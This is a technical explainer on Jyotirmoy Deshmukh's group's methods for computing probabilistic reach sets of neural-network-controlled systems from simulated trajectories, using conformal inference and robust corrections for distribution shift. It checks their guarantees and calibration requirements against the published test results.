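# Jyotirmoy Deshmukh on reachability from data and guarantees under distribution shift

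## Background: reach sets, learned models and conformal inference

Reachability analysis computes which states a moving system can reach within a given time. Engineers use it to check safety, for example to show that a car cannot collide with anything in the next five seconds. The classical methods start from the equations that govern the system, but for a car or drone controlled by a neural network, usable equations often do not exist. Since 2023, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and his collaborators at the University of Southern California (USC) have worked on methods that do not need them. They run a simulator many times and use the recorded runs to compute a region that a new run will stay inside with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. Since 2024, they have also tried to keep that probability valid when the real vehicle behaves differently from the simulator.

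### The researchers and their reasons

Deshmukh is an associate professor of computer science and of electrical and computer engineering. According to his profile on the conference site Researchr, he was previously a principal research engineer at Toyota's North American research arm. Navid Hashemi is the first author of the three main reachability papers. Xin Qin co-wrote the first, and had already combined learned models with conformal inference in a 2022 paper with Deshmukh. Lars Lindemann, a control theorist, was at USC for all three and has since moved to ETH Zürich.

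Their subject is cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls a physical process, especially those in which some of the software is a trained network. Deshmukh writes in the abstract of a May 2025 talk, *Safe Autonomy through Neuro-symbolic AI and Statistical Reasoning*, that "any undesirable system behavior can cause serious harm to human lives or property". Computer scientists have spent decades on algorithms that verify a system against a formal specification, and he sees the challenge as adapting those algorithms to learned components.

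He was more specific in March 2025, in Lindemann and Deshmukh's *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a tutorial for researchers on cyber-physical systems. In his slides, Deshmukh calls reachability analysis "simulation on steroids", because it covers a system's behavior from a neighborhood of starting points, while a simulation shows one run. He then asks, "What do you do when you do not know the dynamics?" In his half of the tutorial, Lindemann argues for statistics because existing verification methods scale badly to large systems or are overly conservative, meaning that they compute a much larger region than necessary. On his closing slide, Deshmukh recommends conformal prediction, another name for conformal inference, as "a versatile tool to get probabilistic guarantees".

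A related worry came up at an October 2025 workshop of the USC Center for Autonomy and AI, which Deshmukh co-directs. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* (2025) quotes Eren Aydemir of the truck maker Ford Otosan: "Deep learning models tend to be overconfident, even when they're wrong". Aydemir's team tried rescaling the network's confidence scores, which helped little. It then had the network analyze each image five times and took disagreement between the answers as a sign of a hard case. Training on the hard cases raised accuracy by 3%. Neither technique yields a statement of the form "the error will stay below this value with 95% probability", which is the goal of the reachability papers.

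### Reach sets from equations and from samples

A state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment. A car on a straight road needs two numbers, position and speed, while a quadcopter in one of the later test cases needs 12. A trajectory is the sequence of states over K time steps. If each state has n components, a trajectory has nK numbers, so 100 steps of the quadcopter's motion take 1,200. A flowpipe, or reach set over time, is a set meant to contain the whole trajectory, and it counts as a failure if the trajectory leaves the set at even one step.

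With known equations, the calculation can be simple. Suppose a car starts between 0 and 1 meters along a road and holds a constant speed between 10 and 11 meters per second. After one second it must be between 10 and 12 meters along, and after two seconds between 20 and 23. Tools such as SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA do the same for many dimensions and for nonlinear motion. When the true set has an awkward shape, they enclose it in a simpler, slightly larger one, so the result leaves out no reachable state.

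Real vehicles rarely come with a description such tools can use. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) list look-up tables, learned components and proprietary black-box functions as the usual obstacles. Randomness is also a difficulty, because many methods that allow for it require linear dynamics.

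The alternative is to work from samples. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), by a different group, points out that one can often take measurements or run a simulator even when a detailed model is missing. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, because no finite number of runs can rule out a rare trajectory that none of them showed. The user picks a confidence level δ, and the method returns a flowpipe that contains a new trajectory with probability at least δ. The failure probability is ε = 1 − δ.

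Other researchers had already computed reach sets from samples. One family of methods uses Christoffel functions to describe the boundary of the reach set with a polynomial. These methods must invert a matrix that grows quickly with the number of state components. At polynomial degree 4, the matrix has 1,820 rows for a system with 12 state components and 31,465 rows for one with 27.

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (2023), Hashemi, Qin and colleagues instead used a surrogate model, a neural network that they trained on sampled trajectories to predict a trajectory from its initial state. The surrogate imitates the entire system, including the vehicle, its surroundings and the separate network that steers the vehicle. Because the researchers know every weight in the surrogate, they have equations for it and can again use set propagation.

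They also count as an advantage that the results cover all systems, possibly infinitely many, that are consistent with the sampled trajectories. This description is generous because, although the method does not depend on which equations produced the data, the probability it reports is specific to the distribution the data came from.

### Pushing a set through a network

The surrogate uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of these units is piecewise linear, which makes it possible to track a whole set of inputs through it at once.

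The sets in question are star sets. As Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, define it, a star set has a center c, some basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a condition P on coefficients μ₁, …, μₘ. It consists of all points

c + μ₁v₁ + … + μₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy P. The car's possible starting states from the example above form a star set with center (0.5, 10.5), basis vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the condition that both coefficients lie between −1 and 1.

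Each layer of the network first multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. For a star set, this step takes little computation because the center becomes Wc + b, each basis vector v becomes Wv, and the condition stays the same. The layer then applies its ReLU units. The result is still a single star if a unit's input has the same sign across the whole set, but it may not be if the input can have either sign.

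If a unit's input x ranges from −1 to 3, the exact method splits the star into one piece where x is negative and the output is 0, and another where x is positive and the output is x. It carries both pieces forward. Each further unit of this kind may double the number of pieces, so 30 of them could produce over a billion. The approximate method keeps one star and encloses both cases in a triangle with (input, output) corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). This is fast, but it includes points that the network cannot produce. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75.

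Both methods are sound, in that neither misses an output the network could give. The approximate one pays for its speed with a larger set, and the excess accumulates from layer to layer. Hashemi and colleagues ease the problem in the 2023 paper by splitting the set of initial states into smaller parts and processing these in parallel. For the computation they rely on existing work on star sets by Dung Tran and others, which is available in a toolbox called NNV. (Deshmukh's slides mention that Hashemi and Tran were interns at Toyota at the same time.)

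The result is a flowpipe for the surrogate, a set that contains everything the network could predict from the allowed starting states. The real system will not follow these predictions exactly, so the flowpipe needs a margin whose width has to be determined.

### Conformal inference

To set the margin, the researchers collect a calibration set of L trajectories that were not used in training. For each trajectory they measure the residual, the size of the surrogate's prediction error, which in the simplest case is a single number. Conformal inference uses these L numbers to bound the residual of the next trajectory.

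The bound is the residual at rank (L + 1)δ, rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 999 calibration residuals and 95% confidence, the bound is the 950th smallest residual, because 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

The proof follows from ranking a new trajectory's residual together with the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 come independently from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case it is no larger than the 950th smallest of the old ones. The "+ 1" in the rule counts the new residual. It also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With 18 residuals, the bound would be the 19th smallest, which does not exist, so 95% confidence requires at least 19 trajectories, and 99% requires at least 99.

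The ranking argument uses only the order of the residuals, so they may follow any distribution. A textbook error bar, by contrast, often assumes a bell curve and is wrong when large errors are more common than the curve implies. The guarantee also holds when the surrogate is inaccurate, but a poor surrogate has large residuals and gets a wide margin, so the flowpipe may be too big to be useful. In a toy example from Lindemann and Deshmukh's tutorial, which calibrates two noisy position sensors at a 95% target, 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of new measurements fell inside the bound for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000.

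The second of those figures is slightly under the target, which does not contradict the theorem, because the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. With 999 residuals, the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a beta distribution (if the residuals vary continuously) with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Some researchers prefer a guarantee that holds for the calibration set in hand, except with a small probability that the user sets. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of guarantee, with a least-squares model in place of the neural network.

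The proof requires the new trajectory to come from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories. Successive states within one trajectory depend heavily on each other, but this does not invalidate the proof, because Hashemi and colleagues treat each trajectory as a single data point and draw the trajectories independently. If the calibration runs all take place on a dry road and the car then drives in the rain, however, its residual will tend to land near the top of the order, and the proof no longer supports the figure of 950 in 1,000. On a slide titled "What's under the rug?", Deshmukh calls the premise of an unchanged distribution a "big assumption".

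### Measuring a distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the simulated data and what the system encounters in deployment. Guarding against it requires a measure of its size. The USC papers mostly use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

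Suppose the surrogate's error is small in 70% of runs in the simulator, medium in 25% and large in 5%, while on the road the figures are 60%, 25% and 15%. The largest difference in probability for any event is 10 points, for example for a large error (5% against 15%), so the total variation distance is 0.10. Adding the absolute differences (10 + 0 + 10 points) and halving the sum gives the same number.

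If the conformal bound holds with 95% probability in the simulator and the distance is 0.10, it holds with at least 85% probability on the road, because no event's probability can drop by more than 10 percentage points. Robust conformal inference, which the 2024 paper uses, compensates for this loss in advance by taking a higher-ranked residual. The bound then holds under any shift up to the shift radius τ, which the user has to choose.

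Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart outcomes are in space. If a simulated drone always stops at exactly 10.00 meters and the real one always stops at 10.01, the two distributions share no outcome, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though a centimeter would hardly matter.

### The papers and their dates

- *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, by Hashemi, Qin, Lindemann and Deshmukh: first posted on 17 September 2023; IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, Singapore, 13–15 December 2023.
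- *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, by Yiqi Zhao, Bardh Hoxha, Georgios Fainekos, Deshmukh and Lindemann: International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems, 2024.
- *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, by Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh: manuscript of 17 July 2024; EMSOFT, a conference on embedded software, 2024.
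- *PCA-DDReach*, by Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh: International Conference on Neuro-symbolic Systems, May 2025.

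## The 2023 method: reach sets from simulated trajectories

In Singapore in December 2023, Hashemi and colleagues presented a method that combines the tools described above. They compute a surrogate's flowpipe and widen it by a separate conformal error bound for each component of the trajectory. The method needs most of its data to combine these bounds.

### From samples to a widened flowpipe

The user first chooses a set of possible initial states and a probability distribution over it. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a uniform distribution. The simulator then repeatedly draws an initial state and runs for K steps. Some of these runs train the surrogate model, and the others form the calibration set.

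In their tests, the researchers trained a network to predict only the next state, then chained K copies of it, each taking the previous copy's output as its input. They did this because a single network that predicts all nK numbers of the trajectory directly from the initial state is hard to train when the dynamics are nonlinear. Errors can accumulate along the chain, but the guarantee still holds because calibration compares the whole chain's prediction with the simulator's trajectory.

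For each calibration trajectory, the researchers record nK residuals, one per component. They keep the residuals separate because position errors and speed errors are different quantities, so adding them would make little sense. For each component, they rank the L residuals and use the conformal rule to pick a high-ranked one as the margin. They then widen the flowpipe by placing a box around each of its points, with the margins as half-widths. The initial state gets no margin because the surrogate receives it as an input.

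### The theorem and the union bound

The user wants the whole trajectory to stay inside the flowpipe with probability at least 1 − ε, but each margin covers only one component. By the theorem, the widened flowpipe meets this target for a new trajectory if each margin holds with probability at least 1 − ε/(nK).

For the proof, write Rⱼ for the new trajectory's residual in component j, and mⱼ for the margin. Conformal inference gives, for each j from 1 to nK,

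Pr(Rⱼ > mⱼ) ≤ ε/(nK).

The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Here there are nK events, so

Pr(Rⱼ > mⱼ for at least one j) ≤ nK × ε/(nK) = ε.

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − ε, every residual is within its margin and the real trajectory lies in the box around the surrogate's prediction. That prediction lies in the surrogate's flowpipe because the flowpipe covers every allowed initial state, so the real trajectory lies in the widened flowpipe with at least the same probability.

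The union bound holds however the errors depend on each other, but it can make the margins much wider than necessary. With 300 components and ε = 1%, each margin may fail in only one trajectory out of 30,000. If a trajectory that broke one margin always broke all 300, the true failure probability would be 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 100. Errors at neighboring time steps do tend to occur together, since the surrogate builds each prediction on the last. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be conservative for large n or K, and in their 2024 paper they replace it with a single residual for the whole trajectory. They also criticize how they trained the first surrogates, because minimizing the average squared error can leave a few very large residuals, and a rule that picks high-ranked residuals is sensitive to those.

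### Three tests

The first test is an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a distance from the car ahead. Its six state components are the position, speed and one internal variable of each car. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the follower between 10 and 11, and both are subject to random noise. The second test is a quadcopter with 12 state components and a neural network as its controller, again with noise. Both tests cover five seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds.

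The third, Laubloomis, is a standard benchmark from biochemistry with seven components. The researchers left out the noise to compare their result with CORA's, which was computed there from the equations of a deterministic system.

| | Cruise control | Quadcopter | Laubloomis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State components n | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Time steps K | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Trajectory components nK | 300 | 600 | 1,400 |
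| Calibration trajectories L | 40,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Generating calibration data | 2 min | 4.5 min | 19 min |
| Training the surrogate | 2 h | 2 h 25 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Conformal inference | 2.7–3.4 s | 2.4–3.6 s | 68–92 s |
| Reachability computation | 9–11 s | 7–8 s | 50–94 s |

The ranges in the last two rows cover ten failure probabilities from 1% to 10%. Once the surrogate exists, a user can therefore try another ε in seconds or a couple of minutes. The cruise-control and quadcopter surrogates were small enough for the exact star-set method. For Laubloomis, the chain of 200 copies has 12,000 ReLU units, and the researchers switched to the approximate method.

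To show how tight the flowpipes are, the researchers plotted them against new simulations, 100,000 each for cruise control and the quadcopter and 100 for Laubloomis. They did not report how many of these trajectories left the flowpipe. They also compared their flowpipe with CORA's only in a plot, without giving the ratio of the two sets' sizes. That ratio would be hard to interpret anyway, because CORA encloses every trajectory from the initial set, while the data-driven flowpipe may miss 1% of them.

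### How many calibration trajectories the theorem needs

The strict level for each component determines how large the calibration set must be. The conformal rule asks for the residual at rank (L + 1)(1 − ε/(nK)), rounded up, and this rank must not exceed L. Solving for L gives

L ≥ nK/ε − 1.

This is the general condition from Lindemann and Deshmukh's survey, applied to a single component. With fewer trajectories, the only valid margin is infinite. Hashemi and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition, L ≥ 2nK/ε − 1 in the notation used here, but it requires about twice as many trajectories as necessary.

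The published figures make it possible to check the three tests at ε = 1%, the value the researchers used for their plots:

- Cruise control needs 300/0.01 − 1 = 29,999 trajectories and had 40,000.
- Laubloomis needs 1,400/0.01 − 1 = 139,999 and had 160,000.
- The quadcopter needs 600/0.01 − 1 = 59,999 and had only 40,000.

The 1% guarantee for the quadcopter therefore does not follow from the theorem, which would require the residual ranked 40,001st in a list of 40,000. The smallest failure probability that the theorem supports with this calibration set is 600/40,001, or about 1.5%, so the guarantee does hold at 2% and at the higher values in the paper's run-time table. The plotted flowpipe may well still fail less than 1% of the time, because the union bound is very conservative.

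Cruise control and Laubloomis pass, but the rule then selects the largest residual in each component, so a single outlying trajectory among 40,000 can set the margin. Using the second-largest residual, which would ignore one outlier per component, requires 2nK/ε − 1 trajectories, the number in the researchers' printed condition. None of the three tests has that many at 1%.

The requirement is easy to meet with a fast simulator, as the data-generation times show. Meeting it with a physical vehicle would be impractical, because 30,000 five-second runs add up to more than 40 hours of driving, not counting the time to reset the vehicle between runs.

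### What the probability averages over

The guarantee is an average over the initial states, so the failure rate from a particular one can be much higher. In Laubloomis, which has no noise, the initial state determines the whole trajectory, so trajectories from a given initial state either always stay inside the flowpipe or always leave it. A failure probability of 1% then means that up to 1% of the initial set, by volume, could fail every time.

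In seven dimensions, 1% of the volume can be a sizable region. For example, the initial states in the upper half of the range in all seven components make up 1/2⁷, or 0.8%, of the set. Under a 99% guarantee alone, all of them could fail. The data in this test rule out a failure region that large, because about 1,250 of the 160,000 calibration trajectories should have started in that corner and the margins cover all of them. The calibration trajectories could still have missed a much smaller failure region.

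In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to conformal methods, including this one. A set can contain nearly all the probability and still miss a rarely visited region far from it, which may be the region that matters for safety. They also prove that the number of samples needed to rule this out grows exponentially with the number of state components. For 12 components, their bound implies that locating the reach set to within a tenth of the initial set's radius with 95% confidence takes at least about 280 million samples.

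That bound applies to methods that use only the end states of the sampled trajectories. The surrogate method propagates the entire initial set through the network, including the parts that the simulator rarely samples, so it misses a remote region only if the network is wrong there. But the network is most likely to be wrong where it had little training data, so the objection still partly holds.

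The probability also averages over calibration sets, but this hardly matters for a single residual at a 95% target when L is large. With 10,000 calibration trajectories, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 0.2 percentage points. The variation between calibration sets matters much more when the margin is the largest residual. In the cruise-control test, each margin is allowed to fail in at most 1 of 30,000 trajectories. If the residuals vary continuously, about 26% of calibration sets would produce a margin that fails more often than that, although the average failure rate over all calibration sets meets the requirement.

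The March 2026 paper *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, from a group led by the Technical University of Munich, avoids averaging over calibration sets by choosing a higher-ranked residual. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Besides ε, the user sets β, the acceptable risk of drawing a calibration set whose flowpipe fails with probability greater than ε.

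With 100 calibration trajectories and ε = 5%, the ordinary rule uses the fifth-largest residual, and coverage falls below 95% for 43.6% of calibration sets. With β = 5%, the new rule uses the second-largest residual and lowers this share to 3.7%. The new rule needs at least 59 trajectories, because the chance that none of them belongs to the worst 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, while with 58 trajectories it is just above β.

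The number 59 does not depend on K, because the Munich group avoids the union bound by measuring each trajectory by a single number, its largest error after scaling. The same guarantee for all 300 margins of the cruise-control test, at ε = 1% and β = 5%, would take about 261,000 trajectories if the risk β were split equally among the margins. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, because its basic version assumes linear dynamics and its experiments use systems with only five and two state components.

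The holdout method is another way to check a finished flowpipe, without conformal inference. The user draws new trajectories, counts how many leave the set, and uses the binomial distribution to bound the true failure probability. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared the two approaches on a nonlinear oscillator. With 1,500 samples and a one-in-a-billion risk of error, the holdout method bounded the failure probability at 2.3% on average, and conformal inference at 2.8%. They recommend the holdout method when the user wants a high-probability guarantee for a set that already exists.

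Hashemi and colleagues had the data for such a check. Reporting how many of the 100,000 new quadcopter trajectories left the flowpipe could have settled the question the theorem leaves open. If no more than about 940 did, the flowpipe's failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Reach sets from Christoffel functions

*Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi, 2023) presents a different method, which needs no surrogate. It starts with states sampled at one future time and uses most of them to compute a polynomial that is low where the samples are dense and high where they are sparse. It then evaluates the polynomial on the remaining N samples and takes the highest value as a threshold. The reach set consists of all points where the polynomial does not exceed the threshold.

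Each sample yields only one number, so the method needs no union bound over the state components. With N samples and confidence 1 − β, the set misses at most 1 − β^(1/N) of the probability. For N = 2,000 and 99% confidence, this bound is about 0.2%, regardless of the dimension of the system or the degree of the polynomial.

The earlier version of the method, from *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021), uses a formula that does depend on both. For a two-dimensional system and a degree setting of 15, it would require more than ten million samples for the same guarantee. Tebjou and colleagues also doubt the earlier version's proof, because that version uses the same samples to construct the polynomial and set the threshold.

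As with the surrogate, a poor fit leaves the guarantee intact but makes the set too large. In a test where the true reach set consists of four separate squares, a polynomial with degree setting 6 wrongly included 49.5% of the unreachable points in the surrounding area, and one with setting 18 included 7.2%. Higher degrees also require inverting a larger matrix. The method's main disadvantage compared with the surrogate is that it covers only one time step, and Tebjou and colleagues write that it does not readily extend to longer horizons.

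## The 2024 method: keeping the guarantee when deployment differs from simulation

In a November 2024 paper in an IEEE journal, Hashemi and colleagues replace the nK separate error bounds of the 2023 method with one bound on the whole trajectory, which requires far less data. They then widen that bound to allow for a distribution shift.

### One residual for the whole trajectory

The researchers still record an error Rⱼ for each component j of a calibration trajectory, but they now multiply each error by a positive scaling factor αⱼ and keep only the largest product:

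R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …), with one term for each of the nK components.

The scaling factors put errors in different units on a common scale. Suppose the factor is 2 for a position error in meters and 5 for a speed error in meters per second. A trajectory with errors of 0.3 meters and 0.1 meters per second then has scaled errors of 0.6 and 0.5, so its residual is 0.6.

Each calibration trajectory now gives one number, and conformal inference uses these numbers to compute one bound, R*. The largest scaled error is at most R* exactly when every scaled error is, so when a new trajectory is within the bound, its error in each component j is at most R*/αⱼ. With R* = 0.8, the margins in the example would be 0.4 meters and 0.16 meters per second. Both margins hold at the same time with probability δ, and the proof needs no union bound.

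The single residual reduces the number of calibration trajectories most when trajectories are long and the confidence level is high. For a quadcopter with n = 12 and K = 100, 9,999 calibration trajectories are enough for a 99.99% guarantee, while the 2023 method would need about 12 million. Hashemi and colleagues give 24 million for the 2023 method because they use the stricter condition from their earlier paper.

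The researchers used 20,000. In 300,000 new simulations the residual stayed within its bound 99.99% of the time, and the flowpipe contained all 10,000 trajectories they checked. Those 10,000 are too few to confirm 99.99% coverage by themselves, since a flowpipe that misses three in every 10,000 trajectories would still pass such a test about 5% of the time. But a trajectory whose residual is within the bound always lies in the flowpipe, so the 300,000 simulations are good evidence for the flowpipe's coverage as well as for the residual bound.

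### Training the surrogate to limit large errors

Hashemi and colleagues now train the surrogate to keep the margins narrow, instead of minimizing the average squared error. They add a trainable number q and use a loss function with two terms. If they plan to calibrate at 95%, q should settle at the residual's 95th percentile.

The first term adds 0.95 times the excess for every training trajectory whose residual is above q, and 0.05 times the shortfall for every one whose residual is below it. Raising q slightly lowers the term by 0.95 times the increase for each trajectory above q and raises it by 0.05 times the increase for each one below. These changes cancel when 5% of the residuals lie above q, which makes q the 95th percentile.

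The second term is q(1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + …), the sum of the margins that a bound of q would produce. Training adjusts the network's weights and the scaling factors together to find a surrogate with narrow margins at the chosen confidence level. If training minimized q alone, it could lower q by shrinking all the scaling factors toward zero, without narrowing any margin.

After training, the researchers use a further set of trajectories to tighten the scaling factors. They narrow each component's margin as far as they can without changing the residual of any of these trajectories. This helps with components whose scaled error is never the largest, and it takes at most half a minute. Without this step, one oscillator flowpipe was visibly looser in their plots.

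To keep errors from accumulating, the researchers also replace the chain of one-step networks from 2023 with a single network for the whole trajectory. For the quadcopter, this network would need 1,200 outputs, which they found impractical to train, so they had it predict only every second time step and interpolated the rest. Interpolation is another matrix multiplication, so star sets pass through it easily. Training still took about two hours.

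To test the new loss, the researchers trained one surrogate with it and another with squared error, both for a small periodic system. The squared-error surrogate led to a wider flowpipe at 95% confidence. However, the surrogates also differed in how their scaling factors were chosen. The new loss trains these factors, but for the squared-error surrogate the researchers set each factor from the largest training error in that component. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better scaling.

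### Robust conformal inference

The method for handling distribution shift comes from *Robust Validation* (2020), by the Stanford statisticians Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues. They note that data rarely stay the same. For example, when other researchers rebuilt two standard image-recognition test sets by the original procedure, the error rates of published models rose by 50–100%. Cauchois and colleagues look for the worst distribution within a given distance of the calibration data, then choose a residual ranked high enough to serve as a bound even under that distribution.

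For total variation distance, this amounts to calibrating at about δ + τ instead of δ. The proof is short. If the bound is the residual at rank k, a new simulated residual stays within it with probability at least k/(L + 1). A shift of at most τ lowers the probability of any event by at most τ, so in deployment the residual stays within the bound with probability at least

k/(L + 1) − τ.

This is at least δ if k is at least (L + 1)(δ + τ).

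This direct argument is useful because the theorem that Hashemi and colleagues cite does not strictly apply. Cauchois and colleagues restrict the theorem to distance measures that heavily penalize new distributions that make rare outcomes much more common, and total variation distance is not one of them.

In the main test, the researchers wanted 77% confidence under any shift up to τ = 0.225, so they had to calibrate at 77% + 22.5% = 99.5%. With L = 10,000 calibration trajectories, ordinary conformal inference at 77% would use the 7,701st smallest residual. *PCA-DDReach*, by Hashemi and colleagues, gives the corrected rank as (L + 1)(1 + 1/L)(δ + τ), rounded up, which is 9,952. The direct argument gives 9,951. The factor of 1 + 1/L is unnecessary here but harmless.

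The correction would have been almost useless with the 2023 method, which uses a separate margin for each trajectory component. With the 100 components in this test, each margin could have had a failure probability of at most 0.23%, and the shift radius would have had to be even smaller.

### Tests with a noisier simulator

The system in this test is a van der Pol oscillator run backward in time. It has two state components, but small differences between its trajectories grow quickly. The researchers followed it for 50 steps, or one second, from a tiny set of initial states. For two other tests, on the quadcopter, they computed one flowpipe at 95% and applied the correction in reverse, which lowers the guarantee to 80% for τ = 0.15 and 70% for τ = 0.25.

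In each case the "real" system was the same simulator with stronger random noise. The researchers chose the noise so that the estimated shift between the two distributions of residuals was just below τ.

| | Oscillator | Quadcopter, smaller shift | Quadcopter, larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target confidence δ | 77% | 80% | 70% |
| Shift radius τ | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Estimated residual shift | 0.2085 | 0.1445 | 0.2395 |
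| Increase in the noise's standard deviation | 38% | 34% | 48% |
| Residual within bound, corrected | 95.87% | 88.58% | 80.50% |
| Residual within bound, uncorrected | 55.73% | 70.86% | 49.64% |
| Trajectory inside flowpipe, corrected | 95.91% | 100% | 100% |
| Trajectory inside flowpipe, uncorrected | 56.52% | 100% | 100% |

The residual bound met its target in all three tests with the correction and in none without it. For the oscillator, the uncorrected figure was 21 points below the intended 77%, about the largest drop that a shift of this size can cause.

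The corrected bound's coverage, by contrast, fell by less than 4 percentage points from 99.5% and stayed far above its target. The correction allows for a shift that moves probability from inside the bound to outside it, but the stronger noise mostly turned small residuals into larger ones that the wide bound still covered. A user who needs only 77% coverage therefore gets a larger flowpipe than necessary.

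The quadcopter's flowpipe contained every trajectory with or without the correction. It was already loose, partly because the researchers had to use the approximate star-set method for the larger network. Only the oscillator test, where the exact method was feasible, shows that the correction can determine whether a flowpipe keeps its guarantee.

The tests also cover a mild gap between simulation and reality. The initial states, equations and controller stayed the same, and only the noise grew. None of the tests involved a drone with a different mass, an effect missing from the simulator, or recordings from a physical vehicle.

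### The ceiling on confidence

The corrected rule works only if δ + τ is below 1, so the confidence level must stay below 1 − τ. With a shift radius τ of 0.15, the limit is 85%. The 99.99% guarantee for the quadcopter would hold only with a shift radius below 0.0001, far smaller than any shift in the tests. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues found the same limit in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), whose analysis the 2024 paper follows. The number of calibration trajectories needed also rises steeply near the limit. At 95% confidence, a shift radius of 0.04 requires at least 99, and one of 0.049 requires 999.

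This ceiling follows from the choice of total variation distance, so a better calculation could not raise it. For any simulator, some system within distance τ behaves identically except that, with probability τ, it does something arbitrarily extreme. No bounded flowpipe can contain that system's trajectories more than 1 − τ of the time.

Some other measures exclude systems that can do something the simulator never does. For example, Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the theorem of Cauchois and colleagues covers, is infinite for these systems. If this divergence is limited, any confidence level below 100% is possible with enough calibration data. But the user would then be assuming that no entirely new kind of failure can occur, and such failures are often what they are worried about.

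### Where the shift radius comes from

The theorem also requires the user to know τ, a limit on the shift. Hashemi and colleagues say it is "usually not known a priori" but can be estimated from data. In their tests, they estimated it by comparing 300,000 trajectories from the simulator with 300,000 from the shifted system.

Anyone with that many trajectories from the deployed system doesn't need a shift correction, because they could calibrate on those trajectories directly. For that, 9,999 trajectories would be enough for 99.99% confidence, and four would be enough for the oscillator's 77% target.

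Zhao and colleagues needed much less data in a test with a simulated robot arm. They took 800 trajectories from each distribution, smoothed each set of residuals into a density curve and compared the two curves to estimate the shift. But 800 deployment trajectories would also be enough for direct calibration at confidence levels up to 99.8%. The theorem also does not account for error in the estimated shift.

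The correction is therefore most useful before any deployment data exist, when τ serves as a safety allowance. Cauchois and colleagues call choosing τ "a fundamental challenge" and suggest a way to base it on the calibration data. They search for groups of inputs on which the predictions are especially poor, then set τ so that the bound holds within those groups too. For a drone, one such group might be the fastest initial states. They describe this method as a heuristic, and it may fall short because a real drone may differ from the simulator in ways that no group of simulated runs resembles.

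A guess for τ that is somewhat too low weakens the guarantee only slightly. For example, if the true shift exceeds τ by 0.03, the guarantee falls by 3 percentage points, from δ to δ − 0.03.

A smaller allowance may also be enough if users know what kind of shift to expect. *Robust Validation* treats a change in the inputs and a change in how outcomes depend on them as one combined shift, which *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes. For the drone, the inputs are the initial states. An operator can often observe how these are changing and correct for that separately, so the worst-case allowance has to cover only the part of the shift that remains unknown.

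### Shift between trajectories and shift between residuals

The theorem in the 2024 paper assumes that the simulated and real distributions of whole trajectories are within τ of each other, but the tests check only that the distributions of residuals are that close. Although Hashemi and colleagues do not report the shift between trajectories, a calculation from their noise levels shows that it must be much larger than τ.

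The oscillator has two components and 50 steps. If the simulator draws fresh noise for each component at each step, a trajectory reflects 100 noise values. Their standard deviation is 0.1 in the simulator and 0.1378 in the shifted system. For two bell curves centered on zero with standard deviations a and b, a common measure of overlap is

√(2ab/(a² + b²)),

which equals 1 for identical curves. Here it is 0.975. For independent values the overlaps multiply, so for all 100 the overlap is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.08. The total variation distance is at least 1 minus the overlap, which makes it at least 0.92. Anyone who knows the equations can work out the noise values from the trajectory, so the same figure applies to trajectories.

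A single noise value is weak evidence of which system produced it, but 100 values together give quite a good estimate of the noise level. At a distance of 0.92, an observer who saw one complete trajectory could tell the two systems apart with at least 96% accuracy.

Under the theorem as stated, the oscillator's guarantee could therefore be at most 8%, not 77%. For the quadcopter, with 1,200 noise values, the overlap is practically zero and the theorem would give no guarantee. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, who track an aircraft's altitude, the noise is 3 feet in one distribution and 3.5 feet in the other. The same calculation gives a shift of at least 0.46 between trajectories, while the shift radius they use for the residuals is 0.142.

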